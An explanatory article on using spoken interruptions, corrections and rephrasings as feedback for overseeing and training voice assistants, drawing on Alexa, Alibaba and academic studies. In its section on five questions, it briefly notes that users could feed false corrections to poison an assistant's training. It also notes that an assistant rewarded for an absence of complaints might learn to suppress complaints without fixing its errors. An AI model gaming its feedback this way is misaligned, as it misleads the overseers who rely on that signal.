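# Spoken corrections and interruptions as feedback for overseeing AI assistants

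## What users say when an assistant goes wrong, and how it can be used

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or ChatGPT's voice mode, is a program that answers or acts on spoken requests. When an assistant makes a mistake, users often react at once by talking over it, groaning, saying "no, I meant the other one", or rephrasing the request. Engineers can use these unprompted reactions to change what the assistant is doing at that moment, or to train it to behave differently later. Both uses depend on interpreting the reactions correctly, which is hard.

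*A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues, describes how Alexa learns. It includes an invented session that will be familiar to smart speaker owners. A user asks for the song "Fearless", and the assistant plays the Pink Floyd song of that name. The user says "stop" and repeats the request word for word, but the assistant plays Pink Floyd again. The user says "stop" a second time and asks for "Fearless" by Taylor Swift, the song they wanted from the start.

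### Kinds of reaction

The session contains several of the reactions that matter here, and small changes to it would bring in the rest.

| Reaction | Meaning | In the "Fearless" session |
|---|---|---|
| Barge-in | The user starts to speak while the assistant is still speaking | "Stop" comes while the assistant is still announcing Pink Floyd |
| Exclamation | A short outburst with no instruction in it | The user groans when Pink Floyd comes on again |
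| Explicit correction | The user says in words that the assistant got it wrong | "No, not that song" |
| Rephrase | The user repeats an earlier request in other words | "Play Fearless by Taylor Swift" |
| Abandonment | The user gives up before getting what they wanted | The user stops the music and walks away |
| Silence | The user says nothing | The Pink Floyd song plays on and nobody objects |

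*A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020), also from Amazon, gives a similar list of signs of dissatisfaction. It lists a command to stop or cancel separately from an interruption. This difference matters for the example because a "stop" said over the music, after the announcement, is an ordinary command, not a barge-in, though the user may be just as annoyed.

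Silence is the hardest of the six to interpret, because a user who says nothing may be satisfied or may have left the room. Liu and colleagues treat long, uninterrupted listening as a sign of satisfaction, and they report that Siri's developers counted listening to a song for more than 30 seconds as a positive response.

### What is wrong, and how to fix it

The two stops in the session show that something is wrong, but only the last request shows how to fix it. Park and colleagues build their method on this difference, using signs of dissatisfaction, such as an interruption, to identify what to fix and a rephrase to identify how. An explicit correction can serve either purpose. "Not that song" only rules out one answer, while "no, the Taylor Swift one" identifies the right one.

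*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how the detail in a user's comment affects a model's ability to fix an answer, using typed text and simulated users. A language model planted an error in a good answer and wrote three comments on it: one said only that the answer was wrong, one named the problem, and one explained the fix. A model then revised the answer with one of the comments or with none. Qwen3-8B, a small model, repaired 49% of the answers with no comment, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told the problem and 81% when told the fix. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, were 86%, 90%, 93% and 96%.

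Even a bare "stop" has some value, but in both models the full remedy brought roughly three times the gain. The test conditions were favourable, since the model that wrote the comments had also planted the error and so always had the correct diagnosis. A real user may not know what went wrong.

### Correcting now and training for later

An oversight signal here is information from a person that lets an assistant, or the company that runs it, notice a wrong action and then stop it, undo it or prevent the next one. Real-time correction uses the signal immediately. If a user asks for "Fearless" and gets the Pink Floyd song instead of the Taylor Swift one, the assistant switches songs. The assistant itself does not change during the session, which is why it can repeat the mistake. Training uses the user's reaction to change the assistant, so that the next request for "Fearless" plays the right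 song the first time. Alexa's learning system does this with rephrased requests that worked.

Misreading a user's reaction has different consequences in real-time correction and in training. If an assistant mistakes a cough for an objection, the user loses a few seconds of music. If the same error occurs in training, it produces an example with the wrong label, and the resulting habit can affect people who never objected to anything. However, engineers have time to compare thousands of sessions and discard the doubtful ones before training, while an assistant correcting itself in real time has a fraction of a second to decide based on one reaction. When the assistant is unlocking a door rather than playing a song, failing to stop is usually much worse than stopping unnecessarily.

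Training on a correction also requires deciding whether it applies to other users. Another listener who asks for "Fearless" may well want Pink Floyd. Don-Yehiya and colleagues met the same difficulty in real typed conversations, where a user might ask for a pasta recipe and only later object that it should be vegan. They used a model to classify whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it classified 47.9% that way. A human annotator checked 165 of these classifications and found 86.1% correct. This suggests that about half of users' objections reflect their own tastes or circumstances. Such feedback is useful for personalising an assistant but misleading if treated as a general rule.

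### The alternatives: annotators and ratings

Companies have traditionally paid people to label what an assistant should have done. Liu and colleagues say that this typically takes tens of thousands of utterances for each domain, such as music or shopping, and that annotators often have to guess. To label "How is the weather in Olympia?", for example, they need to know whether the speaker was in the United States or Greece. Privacy rules may also restrict them to recordings from users who have consented. The person who asked for "Fearless", by contrast, knows which song they meant.

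Another option is to ask users for a rating. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a blog's figure that 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and notes that those who do often hold extreme opinions. Unprompted dissatisfaction is easier to find. In the collection of typed ChatGPT conversations used in the paper, GPT-4 judged that about 12% of 88,920 conversations contained a dissatisfied reaction and 5% a satisfied one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) points out that asking for feedback can also disrupt the conversation, but its own attempt to learn from unprompted reactions in typed chats gave mixed results.

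Researchers on voice assistants call a turn that left the user dissatisfied a defect. Of the feedback that followed defects on Alexa, Liu, Guo and colleagues classed about 93% as implicit (rephrases, barge-ins, stops and the like), 2.5% as unsolicited remarks such as "No, not that song", and 4.5% as replies to a question from the assistant. Many researchers, including Park and colleagues, use "implicit feedback" more broadly, for any evidence of satisfaction or dissatisfaction that users give without being asked for a rating, including spoken complaints. By that definition the share is about 95%. Outright complaints, which a human listener would find easiest to understand, are a very small part of the feedback under either definition. Most of the rest requires inference, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that implicit feedback is noisy, although it scales well and adds no friction for the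 user.

### How a voice assistant works

Most deployed assistants are chains of separate components, according to *DuplexCascade* (2026). In Alexa's version, one component listens for the wake word, the name that activates the assistant. Speech recognition then turns the user's speech into text. Language understanding sorts the text into a domain (music), an intent (play a song) and a title ("Fearless"), and a further step picks one of the recordings with that title. The assistant then passes the request to a program that plays music, composes a reply and speaks it. In many newer chains, a large language model handles the steps between speech recognition and speech output.

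When a user says "stop", any link in the chain may have failed, and the word doesn't identify which. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest that the "Fearless" error came from choosing the wrong recording, but the user would have reacted the same way to a misheard title. A plain transcript also leaves out prosody (the pitch, loudness, speed and rhythm of speech), so a contented "fine" and a furious one look identical to any component that receives only text.

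A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. Chen and Yu (2025), in *From Turn-Taking to Synchronous Dialogue*, a survey of such models, describe the process in short time steps. At step *t* the model chooses its next piece of output, *a*<sub>t</sub>, with a probability that depends on everything it has heard (*e*) and everything it has said (*a*) so far:

*a*<sub>t</sub> ~ P(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e*<sub>t−1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>t−1</sub>)

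Each choice has a limit of 200 milliseconds. Silence is one of the possible outputs, so a model of this kind can stop talking when a user interrupts, without a separate component to switch it off. It must also recognise when to carry on, because listeners use backchannels, short sounds such as "mm-hm", to show they are following without trying to take the turn.

The two designs overlap. A chain can process speech in small pieces and let users interrupt it, and *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) describes hybrids that attach audio components to a text model. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) observed that most speech models in late 2025 still could not listen while they talked, but this has begun to change in products. OpenAI launched a full-duplex voice for ChatGPT in July 2026, including for free users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new GPT-Live lets ChatGPT listen and speak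 at the same time*. It opened the model to outside developers that September, as described in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

The formula above is an example of a policy, the rule or model a system uses to choose its next action or word. A reward is a number that scores what the system did, and training adjusts the policy so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Suppose a user who wants the Taylor Swift song says "play Fearless", and the assistant plays Pink Floyd seven times in ten and Taylor Swift the other three. If every "stop" scores −1 and every song that plays to the end scores +1, training on this user's reactions will gradually make Taylor Swift the more likely choice.

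In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for language models, the scores come from a second model, called a reward model. Engineers train it on people's preferences between answers. Other researchers use a person's live approval or disapproval as the reward, which is called interactive reward.

Reducing feedback to a single number discards much of what the user said. "Stop" and "no, the Taylor Swift one" both become −1, and the artist's name is lost. Some methods therefore keep the words. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives a typed example in which a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence and replies, "I said YES or NO only." A model that reads this reply can often produce the answer it should have given, and the method trains it on the difference between its responses with and without the reply.

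### Repair in ordinary conversation

In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks used recordings of everyday conversation to describe repair, the orderly way people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. They distinguished locating the trouble from fixing it, and found that listeners mostly locate it without supplying the fix. In one recording, a man calls a waitress a waiter, his companion repeats the word as a question, and he corrects himself, although the companion evidently knew the right word.

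Listeners also rarely interrupt to start a repair. They let the speaker finish and often wait a moment longer, which gives the speaker a chance to notice the problem first. A user who interrupts an assistant departs from this pattern, perhaps because the trouble is unusually serious or because people do not bother to be patient with a machine. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from recordings of people talking to each other.

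The request for Taylor Swift has a closer parallel in the same study. Sometimes a speaker learns from the reply that the other person has misunderstood, and repairs the original remark in the next turn, as in "No, I meant the other one." In one example, a speaker asks which ones are closed and which are open, gets an answer about the wrong thing, and explains that she meant the roads, not the shelters.

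*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) found that listeners often start repairs in informal conversation. Across twelve languages, they started 2,053 in 48.5 hours, about one every 1.4 minutes. When a first attempt failed, the next was usually more specific, much as the user in the "Fearless" session first repeats the request and then names the artist. The rate does not apply to assistants, because it comes from friends and relatives chatting and leaves out repairs that speakers make to their own requests.

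A repair does not imply a complaint either. Dingemanse and colleagues estimated that noise raised the probability of a listener choosing an open "huh?", rather than a more specific question, from 39% to 78%. Someone who says "what?" to an assistant may simply have missed its answer, not objected to it.

### Five questions for any reaction

Suppose the microphone picks up the word "stop" ten seconds into the Pink Floyd song. The first question is whether the user said it to the assistant or it came from the television. If the user said it, it may not have been a complaint, because people also stop music they like when the phone rings. If it was a complaint, it could have been about the artist, the volume, or something the assistant did a minute earlier. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for working out which earlier action a piece of feedback refers to.

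A user may also be wrong to correct the assistant. Pink Floyd did record a song called "Fearless", so the assistant's choice was a fair reading of an ambiguous request. On a question of fact, a confident user may reject a correct answer. A user might also deliberately give an assistant false corrections so that it misbehaves for other people. An assistant rewarded for the absence of complaints might learn to prevent complaints without fixing its mistakes.

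## Deciding whether a user who talks over the assistant is objecting

A voice picked up while the assistant is speaking counts as an objection only if the user meant to interrupt and did so because something was wrong with what the assistant was doing. Researchers have studied whether users mean to interrupt much more than why they interrupt. Much of their evidence is recorded human speech, some of it from working telephone services, and it carries over to voice assistants better than typed chat does. The evidence on why users interrupt relies heavily on one laboratory robot.

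### Hearing a user over the assistant's own voice

A voice-activity detector labels each short slice of sound as speech or not speech. The crudest detectors check whether the sound is loud enough, and newer ones use a small neural network. In the simplest barge-in design, the assistant stops talking whenever the detector picks up speech. The assistant stops quickly, but the detector doesn't identify who spoke or what they said.

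Often the nearest voice is the assistant's own, coming back from the loudspeaker. Echo cancellation is the standard way to remove it. The device knows exactly what signal it is playing, *x*, so it can predict how that signal will sound at the microphone and subtract the prediction. If *s* is the user's voice, *n* is noise and *h* ∗ *x* is the played signal after the room has delayed and reflected it, the microphone receives

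*y* = *s* + *n* + *h* ∗ *x*

The device keeps a running estimate *ĥ* of the room's effect and passes on

*e* = *y* − *ĥ* ∗ *x*

Subtracting a perfect estimate of the echo would leave only the user's voice and the noise. The estimate goes wrong when someone moves the speaker or turns it up until it distorts. It is also hard to maintain while the user and the assistant talk at once, because the user's voice then looks like an error in the estimate. The leftover echo can set off the voice-activity detector.

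Speaker recognition checks whose voice it is. A neural network converts a stretch of speech into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the software compares it with an embedding of the user's earlier speech. A person's voice varies from moment to moment. *SpokenUS* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) found an average similarity of 0.84 between a speaker's first turn and their later ones in human recordings, where 1 means identical. The threshold for a match must allow for this variation, and a word as short as "stop" provides little sound to compare.

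Even if all three tools work perfectly, they can show that the device's owner said "right" over the assistant's answer, but not whether the owner wanted the assistant to stop.

### Four causes of false barge-in

*Duplex Conversation* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a telephone customer-service system at Alibaba. The system originally treated a sound as an interruption if the speech recogniser produced any words from it with confidence above a set threshold. When the team examined past calls, only 11% of these triggers were real requests to interrupt. The team attributed the other 89%, the false barge-ins, to four causes.

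| Cause | What it would look like with a music assistant |
|---|---|
| No intention to interrupt | The user says "mm-hm" while the assistant announces the song |
| Noise | The television is on, or people are chatting nearby |
| Echo | The microphone picks up the assistant's own announcement |
| Mistimed turn | The assistant starts to reply too early, and the user's last word lands on top of the reply |

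When an assistant mistimes its turn, it interrupts the user. For example, a user says "play Fearless", pauses to remember the singer, and adds "by Taylor Swift" just as the assistant begins to speak. A log of the session would show the user talking over the assistant, although the user was only finishing a sentence.

Such early starts are common in some systems. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compares several on Full-Duplex-Bench, a public set of tests for full-duplex models. One test uses recorded conversations in which the speaker only pauses, so the system should wait. Moshi, an open full-duplex model, took the turn in 98% of cases, compared with 66% for PersonaPlex, a model built on it, 31% for Google's Gemini Live and 12% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. Lin and colleagues reduce the problem by varying how long the system waits. Normally 0.8 seconds of silence ends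 the caller's turn, but the system allows up to three seconds if the caller sounds unfinished.

To replace the old rule, the Alibaba team trained a classifier on one to five seconds of the caller's latest audio, the transcript so far and the system's previous reply. They reported its precision (the share of its detections that were real interruptions) and recall (the share of real interruptions it detected).

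| Input to the classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 54% | 43% |
| Audio only | 78% | 74% |
| Both, with the previous reply and extra training data | 91% | 86% |

The transcript alone works badly because a passer-by's sentence looks much like a customer's in writing. In live use, the text also ran 0.3 to 0.6 seconds behind the audio, so a classifier that must act quickly often has to act before the words arrive.

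The crowdworkers who labelled the clips were right about 90% of the time, which limits how much a score above 90% can mean. The clips also came from conversation recordings with added noise, not from a sample of live triggers, and precision depends on how common real interruptions are in the sample. The 11% describes only one rule on one company's phone lines, and a different trigger or a quiet room would produce a different share.

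### Telling "mm-hm" from "no"

Backchannels are the hardest false barge-ins to filter out, because they come from the user, in the right place, at a normal speaking volume. They can also turn into interruptions halfway through, as in "yeah, yeah, but I meant the other one".

Xia, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, built SID-Bench, a test set for interruption detection. It contains 3,200 clips of people talking to each other in Chinese and English, plus 500 clips of noise or near-silence. They define an interruption as speech with a new purpose that warrants the other person giving up the turn. Language models marked the word at which each utterance became an interruption, and alignment software found when the speaker began that word.

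The team then measured the share of all clips in which each system wrongly stopped, and how long it took to stop when it should have.

| System | False interruption rate | Delay after a real interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voice-activity detector (FSMN-VAD) | 84% | None |
| Freeze-Omni | 53% | 0.17 s |
| FireRedChat | 48% | 1.05 s |
| Moshi | 12% | 2.52 s |
| The team's own detector | 12% | 0.39 s |

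The 84% in the first row also counts stops that came too early, during an opening "yeah" that later became a real interruption, so it is not the rate of stopping for backchannels alone. Still, it shows that speech detection alone reveals little about intention. Moshi made far fewer mistakes but took two and a half seconds to stop, long enough for an assistant to finish a short sentence. Oddly, it also stopped on 168 of 300 clips that contained little more than breathing or microphone hiss.

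Xia and colleagues' detector feeds the sound into a small language model, which classifies the whole utterance so far each time a new chunk of audio arrives. The assistant stops only after the model outputs "interrupt" three times in a row. They trained the model on clips cut at random points, with extra clips on either side of the moment when a backchannel turned into an interruption. Because they prepared the training labels in much the same way as the test labels, their detector had an advantage over systems trained for other purposes.

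Xia and colleagues also combine the two kinds of error into an average penalty time. The penalty for a false stop is the full planned length of the assistant's turn, for a slow stop it is the delay, and for a missed interruption it is the length of the unwanted speech that follows. By this measure, their detector averaged 0.7 seconds and the plain voice-activity detector averaged 3.6. Because the measure counts only time, it suits an assistant reading out the weather but not one unlocking a door.

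#### Better discrimination or just more reluctance?

An assistant can avoid false stops by being slower to stop for anything. *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates this from a real improvement with two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish a faint signal from noise.

They played recorded human interjections to full-duplex models 0.8, 1.6 or 2.4 seconds into an answer, and checked whether the model stopped within two seconds. Let *I* be the share of interruptions that made the model stop, and *B* the share of backchannels that did. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

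*d*′ = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*I*) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*B*)

*c* = −½ [Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*I*) + Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*B*)]

The first number, *d*′, is larger when the model distinguishes the two kinds of speech better. The second, *c*, is larger when the model is less likely to stop for either kind.

An open model called Lychee-FD stopped for 85.3% of interruptions but also for 50.5% of backchannels. These rates correspond to 1.05 and 0.01 standard deviations on the bell curve, so *d*′, the difference between them, is 1.04. Moshika, a version of Moshi, stopped for 47.2% of interruptions and 27.1% of backchannels, a *d*′ of 0.53. Its developer, the French laboratory Kyutai, later released a retrained version that stopped more often for both interruptions (59.4%) and backchannels (40.7%). The retrained version's *d*′ was slightly lower, at 0.47, so it was no better at telling the two apart.

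Part of the difficulty is that a full-duplex model makes the decision over and over. If *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability of stopping at the *k*-th decision, given that the model has not stopped already, the probability that it stops at some point among *K* decisions is

*S* = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>K</sub>)

Lychee-FD makes a decision every 0.4 seconds, or five in the two-second window. If it had a 10% chance of stopping at each decision, it would stop for 41% of backchannels. Hu and colleagues trained models on *S* directly, raising it for recorded interruptions and lowering it for recorded backchannels. Afterward, Lychee-FD stopped for 95.9% of interruptions and 12.8% of backchannels, with a *d*′ of 2.87. Both error rates fell in all four models they trained. The training and test recordings had different speakers but came from the same project,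 so performance in an ordinary home could be worse.

#### A live test

People competing for a turn to speak tend to raise their pitch and volume and talk faster, while supportive remarks tend to be lower in pitch. Cumbal, Kantharaju and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Finish First*, used such differences in a detector that relied on sound alone, with no transcript. They tried it in a game where pairs of people questioned an animated alien, and the players talked over the alien 1,354 times.

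Two annotators labelled a tenth of these overlaps as intended interruptions or as something else, such as laughter or the players talking to each other. Against their labels, the detector had F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.80, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. The scores dropped to 0.34 and 0.54 when the annotators reviewed 68 of the cases that the detector had classified as interruptions. In many of these cases, the player had spoken during a short pause, but the software counted the alien as still talking because its audio files ended in silence. When the researchers also counted this silence as speech, the scores rose to 0.81 and 0.87. An assistant that cannot accurately track when it is audible will record interruptions that never happened.

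The annotators did not fully agree. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.67 for the general sample and 0.55 for the predicted interruptions. People listening to a recording cannot always tell whether someone meant to interrupt, so a detector trained on their labels cannot be expected to do much better.

### Other people in the room

A bystander may say a clear "no" that has nothing to do with the assistant. Full-Duplex-Bench covers this with two tests, one in which another person speaks to the user and one in which background speech plays. Chen and colleagues compare how often several systems responded to these voices and to real interruptions by the user.

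| System | Responded to the user's interruption | Responded to a side conversation | Responded to background speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 91% | 93% |
| Gemini Live | 33% | 0% | 70% |
| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 58% | 63% |
| Moshi | 50% | 20% | 21% |
| Chen and colleagues' model | 42% | 8% | 6% |

GPT-4o Realtime responded to other people's conversations even more often than to its own user's interruptions. Gemini Live ignored every side conversation, but it carried on with its earlier answer after 55% of real interruptions, so it probably ignored some side conversations only because it tends to keep talking whoever speaks. The results for the two commercial systems date from 2025, before OpenAI launched its full-duplex voice. Xia and colleagues point out that these tests also rely heavily on synthetic speech.

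The same comparison shows why stopping and responding need separate measurements. After a backchannel such as "mm-hm", GPT-4o Realtime gave a new response only 3% of the time. But it typically stopped speaking after 0.21 seconds, about as quickly as for a real interruption, and in 70% of cases it then resumed what it had been saying.

A bystander's words can do more harm when they sound like a correction. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks, "Should we order the new pasta?" and a companion who says, "No, let's just get the usual." Many models treat this as one person changing their mind. In the paper's test set, TPI-Bench, the second speaker cuts into or follows the user's request before the assistant has started to answer. TPI-Bench therefore tests whether a model notices a change of speaker, not how an assistant responds when someone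 talks over it.

A good reply in this test uses the bystander's remark when it helps with the user's request and ignores it otherwise. By that standard, ChatGPT-4o-audio replied well 21% of the time, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model, did so 24% of the time. Telling the Qwen model that several people were in the room and how to treat the bystander raised its score only to 37%, mostly because it began to ignore the bystander whether or not the remark was useful.

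Training on examples of bystanders raised the score to 82%, but the researchers then found that the model relied mostly on the wording and made little use of the voice. They tested it on recordings in which one person spoke all the words, so that "no, let's just get the usual" was the user's own correction. The model treated 86% of these as interruptions by somebody else. When the researchers added single-voice versions of the same sentences and ordinary one-person requests to the training data, this error rate fell to 16%, while the score on real bystanders was little changed at 83%. On 100 recordings of real conversations, the fully trained model scored 60%, compared with 17% for the original model.

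Both mistakes matter for learning from corrections. The original models attribute a companion's objection to the user, and the first trained version would dismiss many of the user's own corrections as someone else's.

### Why users interrupt

Lee, Pyo and colleagues sort intentional interruptions into three types by the user's reason for interrupting, a classification they take from Khouzaimi and colleagues (2015).

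| Reason | Example | Is the user objecting? |
|---|---|---|
| Error recovery | "No, the Taylor Swift one", as the assistant announces Pink Floyd | Yes |
| Clarification | "Which album?", as the assistant lists several | Perhaps, if the answer was unclear |
| Efficiency | "Yes, play it", halfway through a long confirmation | Usually not, because the user has heard enough |

Only error-recovery interruptions are plain objections to what the assistant did. An efficiency interruption can even be a sign of success, since the assistant may have already understood the user when it was cut off. But a user who does this every time may find the assistant long-winded, which is a complaint about its style rather than its actions.

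Lee, Pyo and colleagues' data don't measure how often each reason occurs in real use. They used a language model to insert 79,141 interruptions into existing dialogues, starting from a random quarter of the users' turns. Human judges found 83% of a sample appropriate in context, but the researchers chose how often each reason appears.

The recordings that Hu and colleagues used have a similar limit. They contain five kinds of interruption: asking a further question, rejecting the answer, asking for a repeat, changing the subject and telling the assistant to wait. "That's not what I had in mind" is clearly an objection, but "I'm busy, talk later" is a reason for the assistant to stop talking, not to change its answer. The benchmark's designers fixed the number of recordings, so the mix doesn't show how often people interrupt in each of these ways at home.

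#### What "disruptive" means

*Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (Cao, Moon and colleagues, 2025) has the best count of spontaneous interruptions by type. Twenty-one people talked to a robot during two tasks. In one, they had five minutes to choose items for surviving in a desert. In the other, they prepared a talk on capital punishment while the robot argued the opposite side. They interrupted the robot 121 times in about 207 minutes of conversation.

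The researchers classed 92 of these interruptions (76%) as disruptive, 18 as agreement, 9 as requests for clarification and 2 as attempts to help the robot finish its thought. These categories describe what an interruption does to the conversation, so a disruptive one is not necessarily a complaint. An interruption counts as disruptive if the user takes over the turn to disagree, develop the topic, change the subject or cut short something they do not need to hear.

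Of the 92 disruptive interruptions, 58 were questions. In one, the user was asking for the robot's advice: "Luna, what do you think about adding the pistol to the list?" Another 27 were statements without an opinion, such as a reminder that time was running out. Only seven were statements of opinion, and these included real objections, such as a user saying that a cosmetic mirror was unnecessary. The categories can also miss an objection, because a user who interrupts to ask what the assistant means counts as cooperative by this definition but may be unhappy with a muddled answer.

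Cao and colleagues also encouraged interruptions by setting a countdown, having the robot disagree with people, and programming it to talk for about a minute at a time, once to tell an unrelated story. With so many real interruptions, a robot that stopped for every overlapping voice would have handled 85% of cases successfully. On Alibaba's phone lines, where 89% of triggers were false, the same policy would have been wrong most of the time.

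Cao and colleagues report that their system identified the user's intent correctly in 87 of 98 cases (88.78%). In 43 of the 98, the user had said "Luna" or "stop", which the system treated as disruptive without analysing the intent. A language model classified the other 55 and got 44 right (80%). None of its four categories was "dissatisfied", so even perfect classification would not have shown which interruptions were complaints.

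In its most worrying errors, the system mistook three disruptive interruptions for agreement, and the robot kept talking. Speech recognition had missed the robot's name in two of them. The system also treated apparent agreement of one or two words as a backchannel and anything longer as fuller agreement. Misreading intent is therefore especially harmful when the user says only "no", which is short enough to be treated as a backchannel, like "okay".

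### People's habits

How often a person interrupts depends partly on the person. Komatani, Kawahara and Okuno, in *Analyzing Temporal Transition of Real User's Behaviors in a Spoken Dialogue System*, studied 7,988 calls made between May 2002 and February 2005 to a Kyoto telephone line that told people when their bus would arrive. The speech recognition was primitive by current standards, but the callers were ordinary people trying to catch a bus, and the researchers could follow many of them over time by phone number.

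Barge-ins made up 26.8% of all utterances. The system recognised the important words correctly in 49.6% of them, compared with 82.8% of utterances that came after a prompt had finished. The researchers think many barge-ins were accidents, in which background noise, breathing or a hesitant caller's broken sentence cut off the prompt.

Among the 12 callers who used the service more than 50 times, barge-in rates ranged from 4% to 74%. Three of them interrupted much more as they gained experience, while others barely changed. The system recognized those three callers' speech well from early on or soon came to do so, and they seem to have learned that they could skip prompts they already knew. Callers who had many recognition errors at first tended to listen to every prompt to the end.

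Counting interruptions as complaints can be misleading. The callers with the most to complain about often interrupted least, and some of the heaviest interrupters were the people the service worked best for. If an assistant's interruption rate rises over several months, users may be getting annoyed, or they may have learned how to use it.

How often a caller barges in can still help with the earlier question of whether a barge-in was intentional. When callers barged in on fewer than a fifth of their utterances, the system recognised only 18.9% of those barge-ins correctly, which suggests that most were accidental. For callers who barged in on 60% to 80% of their utterances, the figure was 73.3%. Above 80%, it fell to about 5%, because almost everything the system heard from those callers was background noise.

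Komatani and colleagues suggest ignoring barge-ins from people who rarely make them. In a follow-up, *Predicting ASR errors by exploiting barge-in rate of individual users* (2008), they found that a caller's recent rate worked better than the rate over all past calls, since people change as they get used to a system. But a person who almost never interrupts may have an unusually good reason when they do. Among the callers who interrupted least, the proposed rule would have discarded 1,750 barge-ins that the system misrecognised and 407 that it recognised correctly.

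### How much a detected interruption is worth

How often a detection is correct depends on both the detector's accuracy and the share of sounds that are real interruptions. Suppose 1,000 sounds trigger a rule like Alibaba's, and 110 of them are real interruptions. A better detector that catches 90% of the real ones and fires on 5% of the rest would produce 99 correct detections and about 45 false ones, so 69% of its detections would be correct.

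Now suppose that 60% of real interruptions are complaints. This figure is an assumption, since none of the studies above measured it in everyday use. About 59 of the 144 detections would then be complaints, or 41%. In general, if π is the share of triggers that are real interruptions, *r* is the share of these that the detector catches, *f* is the share of other triggers that set it off, and *q* is the share of real interruptions that are complaints,

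P(complaint | detection) = *q* × *r*π / [*r*π + *f*(1 − π)]

The formula assumes that the detector catches complaints as easily as other interruptions. The table keeps π at 11% and *q* at 60% and varies the detector. Its last two rows use Hu and colleagues' results for Lychee-FD and simplify by counting every false trigger as a backchannel.

| Detector | Real interruptions caught | Fires on other triggers | Detections that are real | Detections that are complaints |
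|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed detector | 90% | 5% | 69% | 41% |
| Same, with fewer false alarms | 90% | 1% | 92% | 55% |
| Lychee-FD before retraining | 85.3% | 50.5% | 17% | 10% |
| Lychee-FD after retraining | 95.9% | 12.8% | 48% | 29% |

Better detection helps a great deal, but it cannot raise the last column above 60%, because the other 40% of real interruptions are not complaints. To get past 60%, an assistant needs evidence about why the user interrupted, which usually means the words that follow. A 41% chance of a complaint may justify a brief pause to listen, but if the same detection were used to label the user as dissatisfied in training data, the label would be wrong more often than right.

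The result also varies by person. As a rough guide, suppose the Kyoto recognition rates are the share of barge-ins that were intentional, 19% for people who rarely interrupt and 73% for people who often do. When the assumed detector flagged a barge-in as intentional, it would be right about 81% of the time for rare interrupters and 98% for frequent ones. But frequent interrupters are probably skipping things they already know. If only 20% of their intentional interruptions were complaints, compared with 60% for rare interrupters, a detection would indicate a complaint about 20% of the time for frequent interrupters and 48% for rare ones.

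## Recognising rephrasings, exclamations and an angry tone

An assistant has to work out both what a user said and how they said it to judge whether they are complaining. This matters even when the user doesn't interrupt, because many dissatisfied users wait for the assistant to finish and then ask again. Most of the evidence on repeated requests and corrections comes from people talking to voice systems. The evidence on tone relies more on actors, synthetic speech and small laboratory studies, so it is a weaker guide to ordinary users.

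### Is it the same request again?

The simplest test for a rephrase is whether two requests look alike. Edit distance counts the letters or words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one request into the other. Software can count sounds in the same way, which helps when the recogniser has spelled one name two ways. To compare meanings, a neural network converts each request into an embedding, as in speaker recognition, but one that represents the sense of the words. For two embeddings *u* and *v*,

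similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

A value near 1 means the requests are close in meaning. "Play something quiet" and "put on soft music" have no words in common but should score highly.

*Detecting Retries of Voice Search Queries* (Levitan and Elson, 2014) shows how such tests fail on real queries to Google. One user asked to navigate to Chiapparelli's, and the recogniser produced "chaparral ease". The user tried again with "Chiapparelli's Little Italy Baltimore", which became "chipper rally's Little Italy Baltimore". The two transcripts have almost nothing in common, although the user wanted the same place both times.

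Levitan and Elson therefore added evidence that the first transcript was wrong, such as low recogniser confidence, no click on the results and a short gap before the next query. They also measured whether each query was a kind that recognisers often mishear. On 982 pairs that they labelled by hand, similarity alone gave 72% accuracy and the full set of evidence gave 81%, compared with 62% for always answering "not a retry". But the program identified only 16.5% of the retries in which the user had changed the wording. It found 25.6% of them without the similarity measures, which compare whole sentences and so give reworded queries low scores.

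Users may also repeat only the part that went wrong. Nguyen, Renkens and colleagues built a model at Apple to handle this (*User-Initiated Repetition-Based Recovery in Multi-Utterance Dialogue Systems*, 2021). If the assistant hears "play Fearless by Tailor Smith" and the user then says "Taylor Swift", such a model merges the two utterances into the intended request.

#### Using the rest of the session

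*Contextual Rephrase Detection for Reducing Friction in Dialogue Systems* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that takes a whole Alexa session as input, including the assistant's replies and the time between turns. For any request, the model predicts which later request, if any, successfully rephrased it.

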